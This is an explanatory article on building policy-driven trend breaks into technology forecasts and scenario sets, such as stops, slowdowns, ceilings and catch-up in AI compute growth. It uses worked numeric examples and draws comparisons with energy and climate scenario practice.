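# Scenarios for Technologies Whose Growth a Policy May Change: Planned Trend Breaks in Compute and AI Forecasts

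## Trends, scenarios and breaks caused by policy

Technology forecasts usually start with trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster measures how fast price, performance or quantity has grown or shrunk and carries that rate forward. This works well as long as the forces behind the growth persist, but a law, treaty or export rule can deliberately change them. A policy break is a change in a technology's growth path caused by such a measure. To allow for one, forecasters write additional scenarios in which growth stops, slows, meets a ceiling, or pauses and later resumes. Energy and climate analysts have long used such scenarios. The need is newer in artificial intelligence (AI), where the computing power that goes into AI systems has multiplied year after year and limits on the pace of development became an active policy question in 2026.

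### Extrapolation on a logarithmic scale

Many technologies improve by a roughly steady percentage each year. A quantity that grows fourfold a year runs 1, 4, 16, 64, 256, and on an ordinary chart the early years vanish against the later ones. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal multiplications, so the same figures fall on a straight line. Write C(t) for the quantity in year t. Then

log C(t) = log C(0) + g·t

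where g, the slope of the line, is the growth rate (for fourfold growth, the logarithm of 4). To extrapolate is to lay a ruler along the line. A change in the growth rate appears as a kink, and lost time as a shift to the right.

Past data can show how reliable trend extrapolation is. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) forecast the costs of 53 technologies using only the data available at past dates, then compared the forecasts with what happened. They modelled each cost as a random walk with drift: the logarithm of next year's cost equals the logarithm of this year's, plus a constant and a random shock. The shocks add up over the years, so errors grow with the forecast horizon even when the forecaster knows the constant exactly. Using this method, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their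 data included several clear breaks in trend, which they judged too small and too rare to prevent useful forecasting. That is good evidence about ordinary breaks but weaker evidence about the effect of an unprecedented policy, because past errors can reflect only the kinds of break that have already occurred.

The choice of statistical model also determines, often without anyone noticing, whether a forecast assumes that growth lost in an interruption will be recovered. A random-walk forecast continues from the latest observation at the old slope, so it never makes up a lost year of growth. The older practice of fitting one fixed line through the data treats every departure as temporary, so its forecasts return to the line.

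### Scenarios, baselines and conditional forecasts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The glossary in its *AR6 WGIII Annex I* defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on consistent assumptions about the driving forces, and distinguishes scenarios from predictions and forecasts. A scenario set is several such descriptions meant to be used together, each with its assumptions stated. Any one scenario may be improbable, as the textbook chapter OTexts' *Scenario forecasting* points out, whereas an ordinary forecast aims at the likely outcome. In practice, scenario sets tend to show smooth paths. Rothman, Raskin and colleagues (2023), in *Global Discontinuity*, attribute this partly to models whose equations fit the past, and partly to the need for governments to agree on the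 scenarios before publication.

A conditional forecast gives the odds of different outcomes if a particular rule takes effect. Sanderson, Scherbov and colleagues (2004) showed in *Conditional Probabilistic Population Forecasting* that, for population figures, the answer to a policymaker's "what if" question can be a full probability distribution. Such a forecast doesn't estimate how likely the rule is. Combining the forecasts with and without the rule into an average weighted by that likelihood can mislead. For example, if compute would reach 4,096 units without the rule and 256 with it, and the rule has a one-in-five chance of taking effect, the weighted average is 3,328 units, which is not the expected level in either case.

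The baseline is the path that a forecaster expects without the policy. The forecaster has to decide which existing measures to include in it. The IPCC notes that a reference scenario may assume no climate policy at all, or only the policies in place or planned at the time. Forecasters of AI chips face the same choice about export controls already in force. Growth in a baseline may also change without any new policy. *AI chips*, a data collection from the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks the inputs to AI, puts growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter at about 2.5 times a year since 2024, slower than in the surge of 2023, while demand still exceeds supply. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives its slowdown from OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending up to 2030, not from any law.

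A slowdown caused by policy can be hard to distinguish in the data from one caused by the market. The American chip designer AMD faced both in 2025. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that AMD's revenue from AI chips fell from about $1.8 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025. In April 2025, new US export controls restricted sales of the MI308, a chip AMD had designed for the Chinese market, and the company took an $800 million charge. Over the same months, demand for another AMD chip, the MI325X, was unexpectedly weak. The revenue figures alone don't show how much of the fall each caused. Revenue recovered in the third quarter, when a new generation of chips arrived.

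Shortages and rules affect future growth differently. A shortage eases as factories expand, and meanwhile firms buy whatever they can get. A rule can end on a single day, by repeal or expiry. By then, the firms it held back may have money, chips or better methods ready to use, a build-up known as compute overhang. A rule also gives people a reason to look for a way round it.

The gap between a scenario and its baseline is usually read as the effect of the policy. Hendry and Pretis (2023), in *Analysing differences between scenarios*, show that this reading holds only if the relations in the model survive the intervention. They generated artificial data in which an agency raises a variable it controls. A model with the right structure for the past projects a clear, apparently significant rise in the outcome. They then let the private sector respond in a way that weakened the link between the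 variable and the outcome just enough to cancel the policy's effect, so the outcome was the same as it would have been without the policy. They compare this response to the illegal travel and large parties that worked against pandemic lockdowns. A cap on large AI training runs would face the same problem if developers could get similar results from many smaller runs.

### Compute and the measures built on it

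Compute means the computing work or capacity used to develop and run AI. Analysts measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and the capacity in chips. Because chips differ greatly in power, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion multiplies the number of chips by the ratio of each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations to the H100's. For example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The peak rates come from chip specifications, and real performance can differ.

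Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same compute produce a more capable model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain as a function f(C), where a new method needs only C/f(C) of compute to match an old method that uses C. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments rose by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. More efficient algorithms contributed a factor of 25, and growth in computing itself contributed a factor of 300,000. Using a single multiplier is convenient, but it hides differences between small and large models. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that one innovation might reduce the compute needed twofold for a small model and tenfold for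 a very large one.

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The evaluation organisation METR runs AI agents on more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve that relates success to human working time, and reads off where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when an AI succeeds it usually finishes several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI can work alone for two hours. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

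### What a break has to specify

"A slowdown" is too vague to calculate with, so a forecaster has to specify when the break starts, which quantity it affects, what shape it has, how well it is enforced, how long it lasts and what follows.

The starting date of a trend break can be hard to set even when the law specifies a date, because firms that expect the rule may buy early. Growth then rises just before it falls.

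The effect of a policy depends more on which quantity it limits, which might be the chips sold each year, the stock of chips in use, or the compute in a single training run. If annual sales stay level, the stock still grows by a constant amount each year, so its line on a logarithmic chart flattens gradually, with no sharp kink. A limit on compute also does not directly limit algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. At that pace, effective compute would grow eightfold even if compute stopped growing for two years. The true figure could well be lower, because some algorithmic gains depend on scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes, and those gains would stop growing if scale did.

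Enforcement determines how much of the world's compute is subject to the rule in practice. The policy may last for a fixed term, indefinitely, or until some condition is met, such as a passed safety test. After it ends, growth may resume at the old rate from a lower level, run faster for a while, or settle at a new rate.

### Four shapes and one example

Let L(t) = log C(t), with L₀ its value in year 0 and g its trend growth rate. The break begins at t₁ and, if it is temporary, ends at t₂. Every path follows L₀ + g·t up to t₁.

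| Shape | Path after t₁ |
|---|---|
| Temporary stop | L₀ + g·t₁ until t₂; then L₀ + g·(t − (t₂ − t₁)) |
| Lower growth rate s, with s < g | L₀ + g·t₁ + s·(t − t₁) |
| Ceiling K | the smaller of L₀ + g·t and log K |
| Stop, then catch-up at rate h, with h > g | L₀ + g·t₁ until t₂; then the smaller of L₀ + g·t and L₀ + g·t₁ + h·(t − t₂) |

In this example, compute starts at 1 and grows fourfold a year, reaching 16 in year 2. The stop lasts from year 2 to year 4. Under the lower rate, compute doubles each year from year 2 onwards. The ceiling is 64. During the catch-up, compute grows sixteenfold a year until it returns to its trend.

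| Year | Trend | Temporary stop | Twofold growth | Ceiling of 64 | Stop, then full catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 16 |
| 4 | 256 | 16 | 64 | 64 | 16 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 64 | 128 | 64 | 256 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 256 | 256 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 1,024 | 512 | 64 | 16,384 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 64 | 65,536 |

In year 6, the temporary stop and the permanently lower growth rate both give 256 units of compute, a sixteenth of trend. In year 8, the stop gives 4,096 and the lower rate 1,024. They diverge because the stop causes a fixed delay, with compute reaching every later level two years behind trend. Under the lower rate, compute doubles each year and the delay grows by half a year every year. The delay grows by a full year every year under the ceiling and returns to zero under the catch-up.

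Imperfect enforcement changes these figures quickly. Suppose the stop holds nine-tenths of the compute at its year 2 level while the remaining tenth keeps growing fourfold a year. The total is then 20.8 in year 3 and 40 in year 4, compared with 16 under full compliance, so to an outside observer the partly enforced stop looks like slower growth.

Statisticians who evaluate past policies use a close relative of these formulas. *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis* writes the expected outcome as

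β₀ + β₁·t + β₂·X + β₃·(t − t*)·X

where t* is the date of the intervention and X is 0 before it and 1 from then on. β₂ is a jump in level and β₃ a change in slope. On a logarithmic scale a temporary stop, once over, leaves only a change in level, and a lower growth rate is only a change in slope. The analyst has to choose the terms from a prior idea of how the policy works, the "impact model".

The equation also needs a baseline, which is usually the old trend carried forward, as in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*. This baseline is wrong if the trend would have changed without the policy. If rising costs would have cut growth to threefold a year from year 2 with or without a rule, the right baseline for year 6 is 1,296. A two-year stop followed by threefold growth gives 144, a ninth of that baseline. An analyst who compares 144 with the old trend's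 4,096 finds a 28-fold loss and attributes to the rule a large reduction that rising costs caused.

### Why early data may not show the shape

Forecasters can often detect a break in trend soon after it happens. In *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) simulated 10,000 series, each with 80 observations before a break in trend. Their test detected large breaks at the first observation afterwards and breaks of almost any size by the fourth or fifth. In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, they model a real case, British demand for money after the Finance Act of 1984, which led to a sharp change of trend.

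Identifying the kind of break takes longer. A single large forecast error may come from an outlier, a step in level or a new trend, so Castle and colleagues want a second error before deciding. Even then, a straight new trend and one that flattens over time passed their tests at similar rates in the first few observations. The wrong one became apparent only as the two lines moved apart.

AI data cover less time and are less precise than the data in those simulations. Epoch AI's chip estimates are quarterly and begin in 2022 or later, and most of their 90% intervals span a factor of about two. In year 3 of the example, a complete stop and twofold growth differ by only that factor. The ceiling is even harder to detect, because in year 3 it coincides with the trend. Similarly, METR says it does not fit an S-shaped curve to its time horizons because the early part of such a curve looks exponential,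 so small differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

Better measurement would help with all of this, but observations made during the stop can't show whether the two-year delay will be permanent or the firms will fully catch up. Through year 4, the figures are 16, 16 and 16 in both cases. The difference depends on what the firms do after the rule lifts.

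## Methods for building breaks into a scenario set

Forecasters have to add future trend breaks by judgement, because past data doesn't contain them. Most of the procedures for doing this grew out of military and corporate planning in the decades after the Second World War. In some, planners write a few contrasting stories about the future and judge them by their plausibility. In others, they start with a trend and adjust it for the estimated odds of particular events. Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* counts both among the main schools of scenario planning. The schools disagree about whether scenarios should be given probabilities.

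### Two uncertain drivers

The best-known procedure produces four scenarios from two uncertainties. *Applied Futurism* (Mills and Bishop, 2000), a study note for actuaries, describes a version that draws on planning at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Planners first state the decision that the scenarios should inform. They list what is constant and what is changing, then pick out the forces that matter most to the decision and are most uncertain. They give each chosen force two possible outcomes and use each combination of outcomes as the basis for a scenario. They then write the story of how the world gets from the present to each combination.

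Two forces give four scenarios, three give eight and four give sixteen, so the choice of forces matters a great deal. When the US Air War College tried the method in 1996 with three forces, it wrote up only four of the eight combinations and added a fifth scenario with no major transformation.

A policy can serve as one of the forces. Suppose that one driver is whether a two-year stop on compute growth takes effect, and the other is how fast methods improve. Without the stop, compute grows fourfold a year. After two years, effective compute stands at these multiples of its starting level:

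| | Methods improve threefold a year | Methods improve 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 144 | 36 |
| Two-year stop | 9 | 2.25 |

The stop makes a sixteenfold difference in both columns, but only because the calculation treats the drivers as independent. Mills and Bishop recommend independent uncertainties because they spread the scenarios over a wide range, but policy often depends on the other drivers. A government may impose the stop because methods are improving fast, which makes the bottom right cell unlikely. The stop may also slow that improvement, since researchers need compute to test new methods, and then the 9 is too high.

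Two outcomes also leave little room for the details a break has to specify. "Stop" in this table means a perfectly enforced stop of exactly two years. A stop that the government repeals after eight months, or that covers half the world's chips, has no cell, so the planner has to write it up as a variant or leave it out.

Whether a policy should be a scenario driver or a strategy to test also depends on who is planning. *An updated scenario typology* (Van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003), which reviews about 70 scenario studies, distinguishes an organisation's wider surroundings, which it cannot directly influence, from the field in which it acts. A compute limit is part of a chip company's surroundings, so the company can reasonably use it as a driver. For the government considering the limit, it is a choice and belongs among the strategies tested in every scenario. Sponsors don't always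 keep drivers and strategies separate. In one of the studies, on Dutch land use in 2030, the team had written three scenarios of possible futures when the minister asked for a fourth that incorporated current strategy. Van Notten and colleagues count this request as an outside constraint on an exploratory exercise.

Some planners skip the search for drivers and write a standard set of scenarios: one surprise-free, one optimistic, one pessimistic, and one or two wild cards, meaning improbable events with large effects. This method is quick, though Mills and Bishop warn that the stories may be less insightful. A legal limit on compute easily ends up as the wild card in such a set, and readers will then assume it is improbable even if the planners don't.

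### Trend impact analysis

Trend impact analysis quantifies the break. The Millennium Project (2024), a network of futures researchers, credits the method to Theodore Gordon, who also helped invent cross-impact analysis. Mills and Bishop date it to the late 1970s, when forecasters were losing confidence in methods that simply extended past trends.

The analyst fits a curve to the historical data and extrapolates it. A panel of experts then lists events that would bend the curve, often through a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, panellists answer questionnaires over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Each event has to be plausible, capable of a large effect, and specific enough that people can later tell whether it happened. Adam Gordon's *A DEFT Approach to Trend-Based Foresight* (2010) offers a checklist that can help find such events, covering the drivers,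 enablers, friction and "turners" behind a trend. For compute, these might be demand for AI services, chip factories, electricity shortages, and law.

For each event, the panel estimates the probability that it will have happened by each of several dates. It also estimates how many years after the event its effect will begin, peak and level off, and how large the peak and lasting effects will be. In one illustration from Mills and Bishop, an event has a 15% chance of happening by 2000, 25% by 2010 and 50% by 2020. These probabilities are cumulative, so the chance that the event happens between 2010 and 2020 is 25%. The event begins to affect the trend after two years, raises it by 15% after five, and leaves it 5% below the original path from the tenth year on.

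The analyst multiplies each effect by its probability and adjusts the baseline by the total. If the baseline for some future year is 100, and a policy with a 0.3 probability of adoption would cut it by 40%, the expected cut is 0.3 × 40, or 12, and the adjusted forecast is 88. This matches neither possible outcome, since the figure would be 100 without the policy and 60 with it.

A simulation shows this better. In each run, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.3, it treats the policy as adopted and records 60. Otherwise it records 100. After thousands of runs, about three in ten have ended at 60, so the lower quartile is 60 and the median and upper quartile are both 100.

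Suppose the effect begins one year after adoption, rises evenly to its 40% maximum after three years, then falls evenly to 10% by the fifth year and remains there. The baseline stays at 100 throughout.

| Year | Policy adopted in year 0 | Mean, with a 0.3 chance of adoption in year 0 | Mean, with a 0.1 chance of adoption in each of years 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 94 | 98 |
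| 3 | 60 | 88 | 94 |
| 4 | 75 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| 5 | 90 | 97 | 92.5 |
| 6 | 90 | 97 | 95.5 |
| 7 | 90 | 97 | 97 |

The figure falls to 60 three years after governments adopt this policy, whatever the adoption date. But the mean in the last column never drops below 91.5, because the low point comes in different years in different runs, and averaging them turns a sharp break into a gentle dip. The quartiles may not show the break at all. In year 3 of the last column, eight runs in ten are still at 100, so the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile are all 100. To show the break, a forecaster has to print some of the individual runs.

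The panel's estimates also describe some shapes of break better than others. If compute grows fourfold a year, a two-year stop without catch-up leaves it permanently at a sixteenth of trend, so the maximum and lasting effects are both a cut of about 94%. A stop with full catch-up has the same maximum effect but no lasting effect. The effect of a permanently lower growth rate never settles at a fixed percentage, because compute falls further below trend every year. The analyst can only approximate this break by dating the final effect after the end of the forecast.

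Mills and Bishop add the expected effects of separate events, which causes little error when each effect is a few per cent but can fail when effects are large. If one policy in a simulated run cuts compute by 40% and another cuts it by 70%, adding the cuts gives a 110% reduction, which is impossible. Multiplying the remaining shares, 0.6 and 0.3, leaves 18% of the original compute.

*An enhanced approach for Trend Impact Analysis* (Agami, Omran and colleagues, 2008) extended the method by giving each event degrees of severity. For a policy, severity could represent how well governments enforce it. If the policy in the example is equally likely to cut the figure by 10% or by 70%, the average cut is still 40% and the mean is still 88. But the possible outcomes are now 100, 90 and 30, so a planner who had prepared for 60 would not be ready for any of them.

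Mills and Bishop list several American agencies that used the method, including the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Science Foundation, and say it is most often used to compare policies. They acknowledge that no panel can list every event that matters, and that the probabilities, delays and effects of the listed events are hard to estimate. The baseline also needs checking, because if the historical data already include years under export controls, listing those controls as a future event counts their effect twice.

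### Cross-impact analysis

Basic trend impact analysis treats events as unrelated, but policies are usually related. If one large government limits AI compute, others may become more willing to follow, or they may refuse because they see a chance to gain an advantage. Cross-impact analysis accounts for these links by letting one event change the probability of another.

The cross-impact method began in 1966 with Gordon and Olaf Helmer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. They first turned it into *Future*, a promotional game for Kaiser Aluminum (Gordon, 1994, *Cross-Impact Method*). Each card named a future event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to read how it changed the probabilities of other events. Players could also invest in an event they wanted,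 which was a simple form of policy.

Suppose, for example, that one government has a 0.3 chance of limiting compute and a second has a 0.2 chance. If the first acts, the second's chance rises to 0.5. The second's chance must then be about 0.07 if the first does not act, so that its overall chance remains 0.2. Suppose also that compute would be 100 without limits, 60 under the first government's limit alone, 80 under the second's alone, and 30 under both, because developers would have fewer places to move to.

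| Which governments act | Compute | Probability if the decisions are unrelated | Probability if the first influences the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Only the first | 60 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Only the second | 80 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Both | 30 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Governments that influence each other tend to act together or not at all, so the chance of the deepest cut rises from 6% to 15%, and the chance of no limit also rises. The mean barely changes, from 83.4 to 82.5, so a forecaster who reports only the mean would see almost no reason to consider the link between governments.

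Experts cannot choose these numbers freely. Call the events A and B. If the initial probabilities already allow for the events' influence on each other, then

(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(A) ≤ P(B given A) ≤ P(B) / P(A)

with zero as the lower limit where the left side is negative. Gordon explains the rule with an event that has a 0.50 chance and another that has a 0.60 chance. Out of 100 possible futures, the first happens in 50 and the second in 60, so they must coincide in at least 10 and can coincide in at most 50. Given the second event, the first therefore has a probability between 10/60 and 50/60, or 0.17 and 0.83. An expert who answers 0.9 has contradicted an earlier answer and has to decide which one to change. Gordon considers this kind of correction one of the main benefits of the exercise.

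With more events, a computer program picks one at random, draws a random number to decide whether it happens, adjusts the odds of the events not yet decided, and continues until it has decided them all. It repeats this process many times and counts how often each event occurs. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. In the two-government example, a limit by the first government raises the odds of a limit by the second from 0.25 to 1, so the program multiplies them by four.

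To test a policy, the analyst changes the probabilities the policy would directly affect and runs the program again. In Gordon's illustrative example for the chemical industry, experts put the probability of declining returns on conventional research at 0.20, rising to 0.40 if governments intervene more in innovation. When Gordon makes the intervention certain, the program calculates a 0.29 probability of declining returns.

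Most of the shortfall seems to come from the random order. In about half the runs, the program settles the research question before it reaches the intervention, so the intervention comes too late to affect it. The other events in the example also shift by about half as much as the experts stated. This would seriously understate the effect of a law known to come first. Gordon and colleagues at the Institute for the Future experimented with versions that step through time, which can keep events in their proper order.

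The number of conditional probabilities required grows quickly, from 90 for ten events to 1,560 for 40, and Gordon warns that participants may well fall asleep during the task. The matrix also covers only pairs of events, but a compute limit might take hold only if, say, two governments and the main chip manufacturer all cooperated.

Turning the results into a scenario can undo much of this effort. Gordon describes a 1972 procedure in which Murray Turoff assumed that events with a probability below 0.5 did not happen and that all others did. Under that rule, a policy with a probability of 0.3 is left out of the scenario unless other events raise its probability to at least 0.5.

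### Assumption-based planning and signposts

Planners can also start from an existing plan. In assumption-based planning, which researchers at RAND developed for the US Army around 1990, they list the plan's assumptions and keep those that are both load-bearing, meaning that their failure would force a major change of plan, and vulnerable, meaning that they could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime. For each one, they choose signposts, which are observations that would show the assumption beginning to fail. They also choose shaping actions, which help the assumption hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

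A company building a data centre to train very large AI models in three years' time might assume that no law will limit the size of a training run. A signpost might be a government hiring inspectors or ordering chip makers to report their customers. The company could try to shape the outcome by offering regulators voluntary inspections, and hedge by designing the building to serve ordinary customers too.

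Signposts are equally useful with a set of scenarios, where they indicate which one is unfolding. Mills and Bishop treat monitoring as an optional last stage of scenario work and are fairly optimistic about it, since in their view most uncertainties take time to resolve and so give some warning. How much a signpost tells the planner depends on how differently it behaves in each scenario. Suppose a policy has a 0.3 chance, and that a certain step, such as the hiring of inspectors, happens in 80% of the cases where the policy follows and 20% of those where it does not. Once planners see the step, the probability rises to

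(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

If the step happens in 60% of the cases where nothing follows, as may be true of introducing a bill, the same calculation gives only 0.36. Dramatic announcements can be poor signposts if governments make them often.

The compute trend is a poor indicator of which scenario is unfolding. One weak quarter of chip estimates proves little, and a burst of buying before a limit takes effect looks like evidence for the scenario with no limit. Budgets and inspection staff are likely to be better indicators before the limit starts. During a stop, stocks of unused chips and half-finished data centres would suggest that firms could catch up later, which the compute figures cannot show.

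### Why scenario sets stay smooth

None of these procedures guarantees that a published scenario set contains a break. Van Notten and colleagues distinguish trend scenarios, which follow a roughly straight path, from peripheral scenarios, which follow a discontinuous one. They found many projects that claimed to offer alternative futures but were at best marginally unconventional, though other readers might judge those projects differently.

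One of their examples of the peripheral type is VISIONS, a project for the European Commission that ran from 1998 to 2001 and produced three scenarios for Europe over the next 50 years. Its breaks included extreme climatic change and the failure of European integration. The team presented them beside the main scenarios to prompt the imagination, and critics found the selection somewhat arbitrary.

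Van Notten's doctoral thesis, *Writing on the Wall* (2005), concluded that scenario studies do not routinely consider discontinuity. Van Notten held the organisations that commission these studies partly responsible. A study benefits if its sponsor fosters a "culture of curiosity" about possible breaks, and a sponsor who merely orders insights about the future is less likely to get them.

Rothman and colleagues call the habit of leaving discontinuities out of scenarios "continuity bias" and trace it through fifty years of global scenarios. *The Limits to Growth*, from 1972, described large social changes. The IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000 explicitly left out "surprise" and "disaster" futures. The teams behind the climate scenarios of the 2010s acknowledged discontinuity but did not put it into their simulations. Besides the pressures of modelling and politics, Rothman and colleagues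 point to a belief that surprises average out in the long run and to professional caution, since researchers who want their scenarios to look scientific hesitate to include anything that seems speculative.

Their account draws on their own experience and mainly concerns global environmental studies. They accept that business and military planners may pay more attention to surprise. Their definition of a discontinuity is also narrow for compute and AI forecasts. It covers lasting changes in how a system works, but not disturbances after which the system returns to its old path. A two-year halt in compute growth followed by full catch-up would not qualify, however much it mattered in the meantime.

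A planner can justify leaving out any particular break on the grounds that it is unlikely. At a National Academies workshop, the systems researcher John Casti described the paradox: surprises happen, but no one particular surprise ever does. If ten possible breaks are independent and each has a 5% chance, a planner who examines them one at a time will reject them all as unlikely, yet the chance that at least one happens is about 40%. Policy breaks should be easier to include than most, because governments usually debate a law in public before passing it. But its final terms may remain open until late, so the planner has to choose among many versions, each of them improbable.

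Some large breaks build up from a slow process, or from several trends that look unremarkable separately. Researchers call such a break a "hidden discontinuity". Suppose that export licensing, planning rules for data centres and limits on electricity connections each lower the annual growth factor of compute by a tenth. Growth slows from fourfold to about 2.9-fold a year, and after five years compute is at roughly a fifth of its old trend. A panel looking for single events with a large effect could reasonably have rejected all three.

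One method is to add wild cards to finished scenarios and see what changes. Rothman and colleagues cite researchers who added shocks to a set of climate scenarios, including a global pandemic and a collapse of the internet. Rothman and colleagues are less hopeful about the two-driver method, because varying one or two quantities cannot represent a change in the whole system. They also argue that the world after a break may need different equations from the world before it. For a compute limit, modelers would then have to work out again how firms divide their money between chips and research on methods, instead of reusing the pattern from before the limit.

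### Tests of the methods

Much of the technical criticism of cross-impact analysis concerns whether its probabilities are consistent with one another. In *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, Jackson and Lawton (1976) set out the conditions that a group of probabilities must meet to be possible, and expressed misgivings about current practice. They also derived limits on the chance that several events all happen or that none do, which could replace the random simulation. A chapter in The Millennium Project's methods handbook still notes that most methods of this kind produce incoherent probabilities, and that attempts to fix this have not fully succeeded. *Cross-impact analysis experimentation* reports an experiment on how revising the initial probabilities changes the ranking of events. Such work can show that an answer is inconsistent or fragile, but a consistent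 answer may still be wrong.

Cross-impact analysis assumes, at least in some uses, that experts judge conditional probabilities more accurately than unconditional ones. Gordon called this assumption unproved in 1994. The accuracy of story-based scenarios is hard to study because researchers have few similar exercises to compare. Crawford cites the scenario researcher Thomas Chermack's observation that planners usually customise their methods, and that time spans and settings vary between projects.

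None of the works on trend impact and cross-impact analysis described here checks old forecasts against what followed, as Farmer and Lafond did for plain extrapolation. Such a test would be feasible, since trend impact analysis already requires events that people can verify afterwards. A researcher could score the probabilities in old studies and see whether the adjusted forecasts were more accurate than the unadjusted baselines. The estimates of delay and size would be harder to score, because they can be checked only for events that happened.

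## How energy forecasters handle policy, and how their scenarios turned out

Energy and climate forecasters have sorted scenarios by policy for decades, so others can now compare some old projections with what happened. The scenario families differ mainly in how they treat policies that governments have not yet adopted. Some leave these policies out, some include them once a government has firm plans, some impose them at a chosen date, and one includes predictions of them.

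### Counting existing and planned policies

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that analyses energy markets and policy, publishes the annual *World Energy Outlook*. The latest edition appeared on 19 November 2026. Evans's *IEA* (2026) describes the edition's three main scenarios. The current policies scenario includes only measures already passed or in force. The stated policies scenario adds measures that governments have firmly developed but not yet brought into force. The net-zero scenario starts with a limit of 1.5 °C of warming in 2100 and works backwards to the changes that would achieve it.

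From 2021 the agency also modelled a scenario in which every government meets its pledges in full and on time. The IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) explains that the agency dropped this scenario because many countries had not yet updated their pledges.

The table's figures are for the 2026 edition. The first two emissions figures come from Révolution Énergétique's *Le monde ne se décarbone pas assez vite*, and the rest come from Down To Earth's *COP31*. Electricity supplied 23% of final energy in 2025.

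| Scenario | Electricity's share of final energy, 2035 | CO₂ emissions, 2050 | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 28% | about 38 billion tonnes a year | about 2.9 °C |
| Stated policies | 29% | about 30 billion tonnes a year | about 2.5 °C |
| Net zero | 35% | net zero | below 1.5 °C, after a peak of about 1.7 °C |

Forecasters using this approach need a cut-off date, which was August 2026 for the current policies scenario, and a rule for measures that expire. For example, Japan's fuel standard for new cars aims for about 4 litres per 100 km in 2030. In the current policies scenario, the IEA keeps new cars at that level after 2030. In the stated policies scenario, it assumes that Japan keeps tightening the standard, to about 3 litres in 2050. Neither scenario lets the standard lapse, so neither rule fits a limit that ends on its expiry date, like the temporary stop in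 the earlier examples.

The two scenarios also differ in their assumptions about technology, because the agency generally assumes slower progress against technical and commercial barriers under current policies. Bousso (2025), in *IEA's bullish oil outlook is a nod to Trump*, criticised the 2025 edition's result that electric cars reach 90% of sales in China and the European Union by 2035 but stay near 15% elsewhere. The United States had removed some subsidies, but electric cars were also getting cheaper worldwide. Attributing the whole gap between the scenarios to policy would therefore overlook the part that comes from different assumptions about technology.

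Scenarios that count only existing or planned policies can also be slow to reflect a crisis. The disruption of oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz began in early 2026 and caused what the agency called the largest energy shock in history. Yet Evans found that the main scenarios had changed little from the year before. The agency modeled a stronger political reaction separately, in an "Additional Response Case". By 2035, electric car sales in energy-importing regions are about 10% higher in this case than under stated policies, and heat pump sales are 50% higher.

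### Keeping society and policy separate

For the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), climate researchers instead begin with five storylines about population, income, inequality and technology that assume no new climate policy. The storylines range from a turn towards sustainability to rapid growth powered by fossil fuels. Researchers then add separate assumptions about which countries act, when and how, and tighten policy in a model until the model meets a climate target. They can therefore change the target without changing the storyline, and vice versa.

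In the middle-of-the-road storyline, SSP2, the world economy grows from $112 trillion in 2015 to $281 trillion in 2050, and the population reaches 9.5 billion (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025, *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V*).

A storyline without climate policy becomes less useful as a baseline once governments adopt climate policies. In April 2026 the committee that prepares scenarios for climate models retired several of the highest ones, including SSP5-8.5, which combines the fossil-fuelled storyline with very high emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues, who introduced the replacements, called those emissions implausible because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, welcomed the decision but disputed the first two reasons. The reason matters to forecasters because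 a scenario overtaken by new policy may have been a reasonable baseline when it was written, unlike one that was never plausible.

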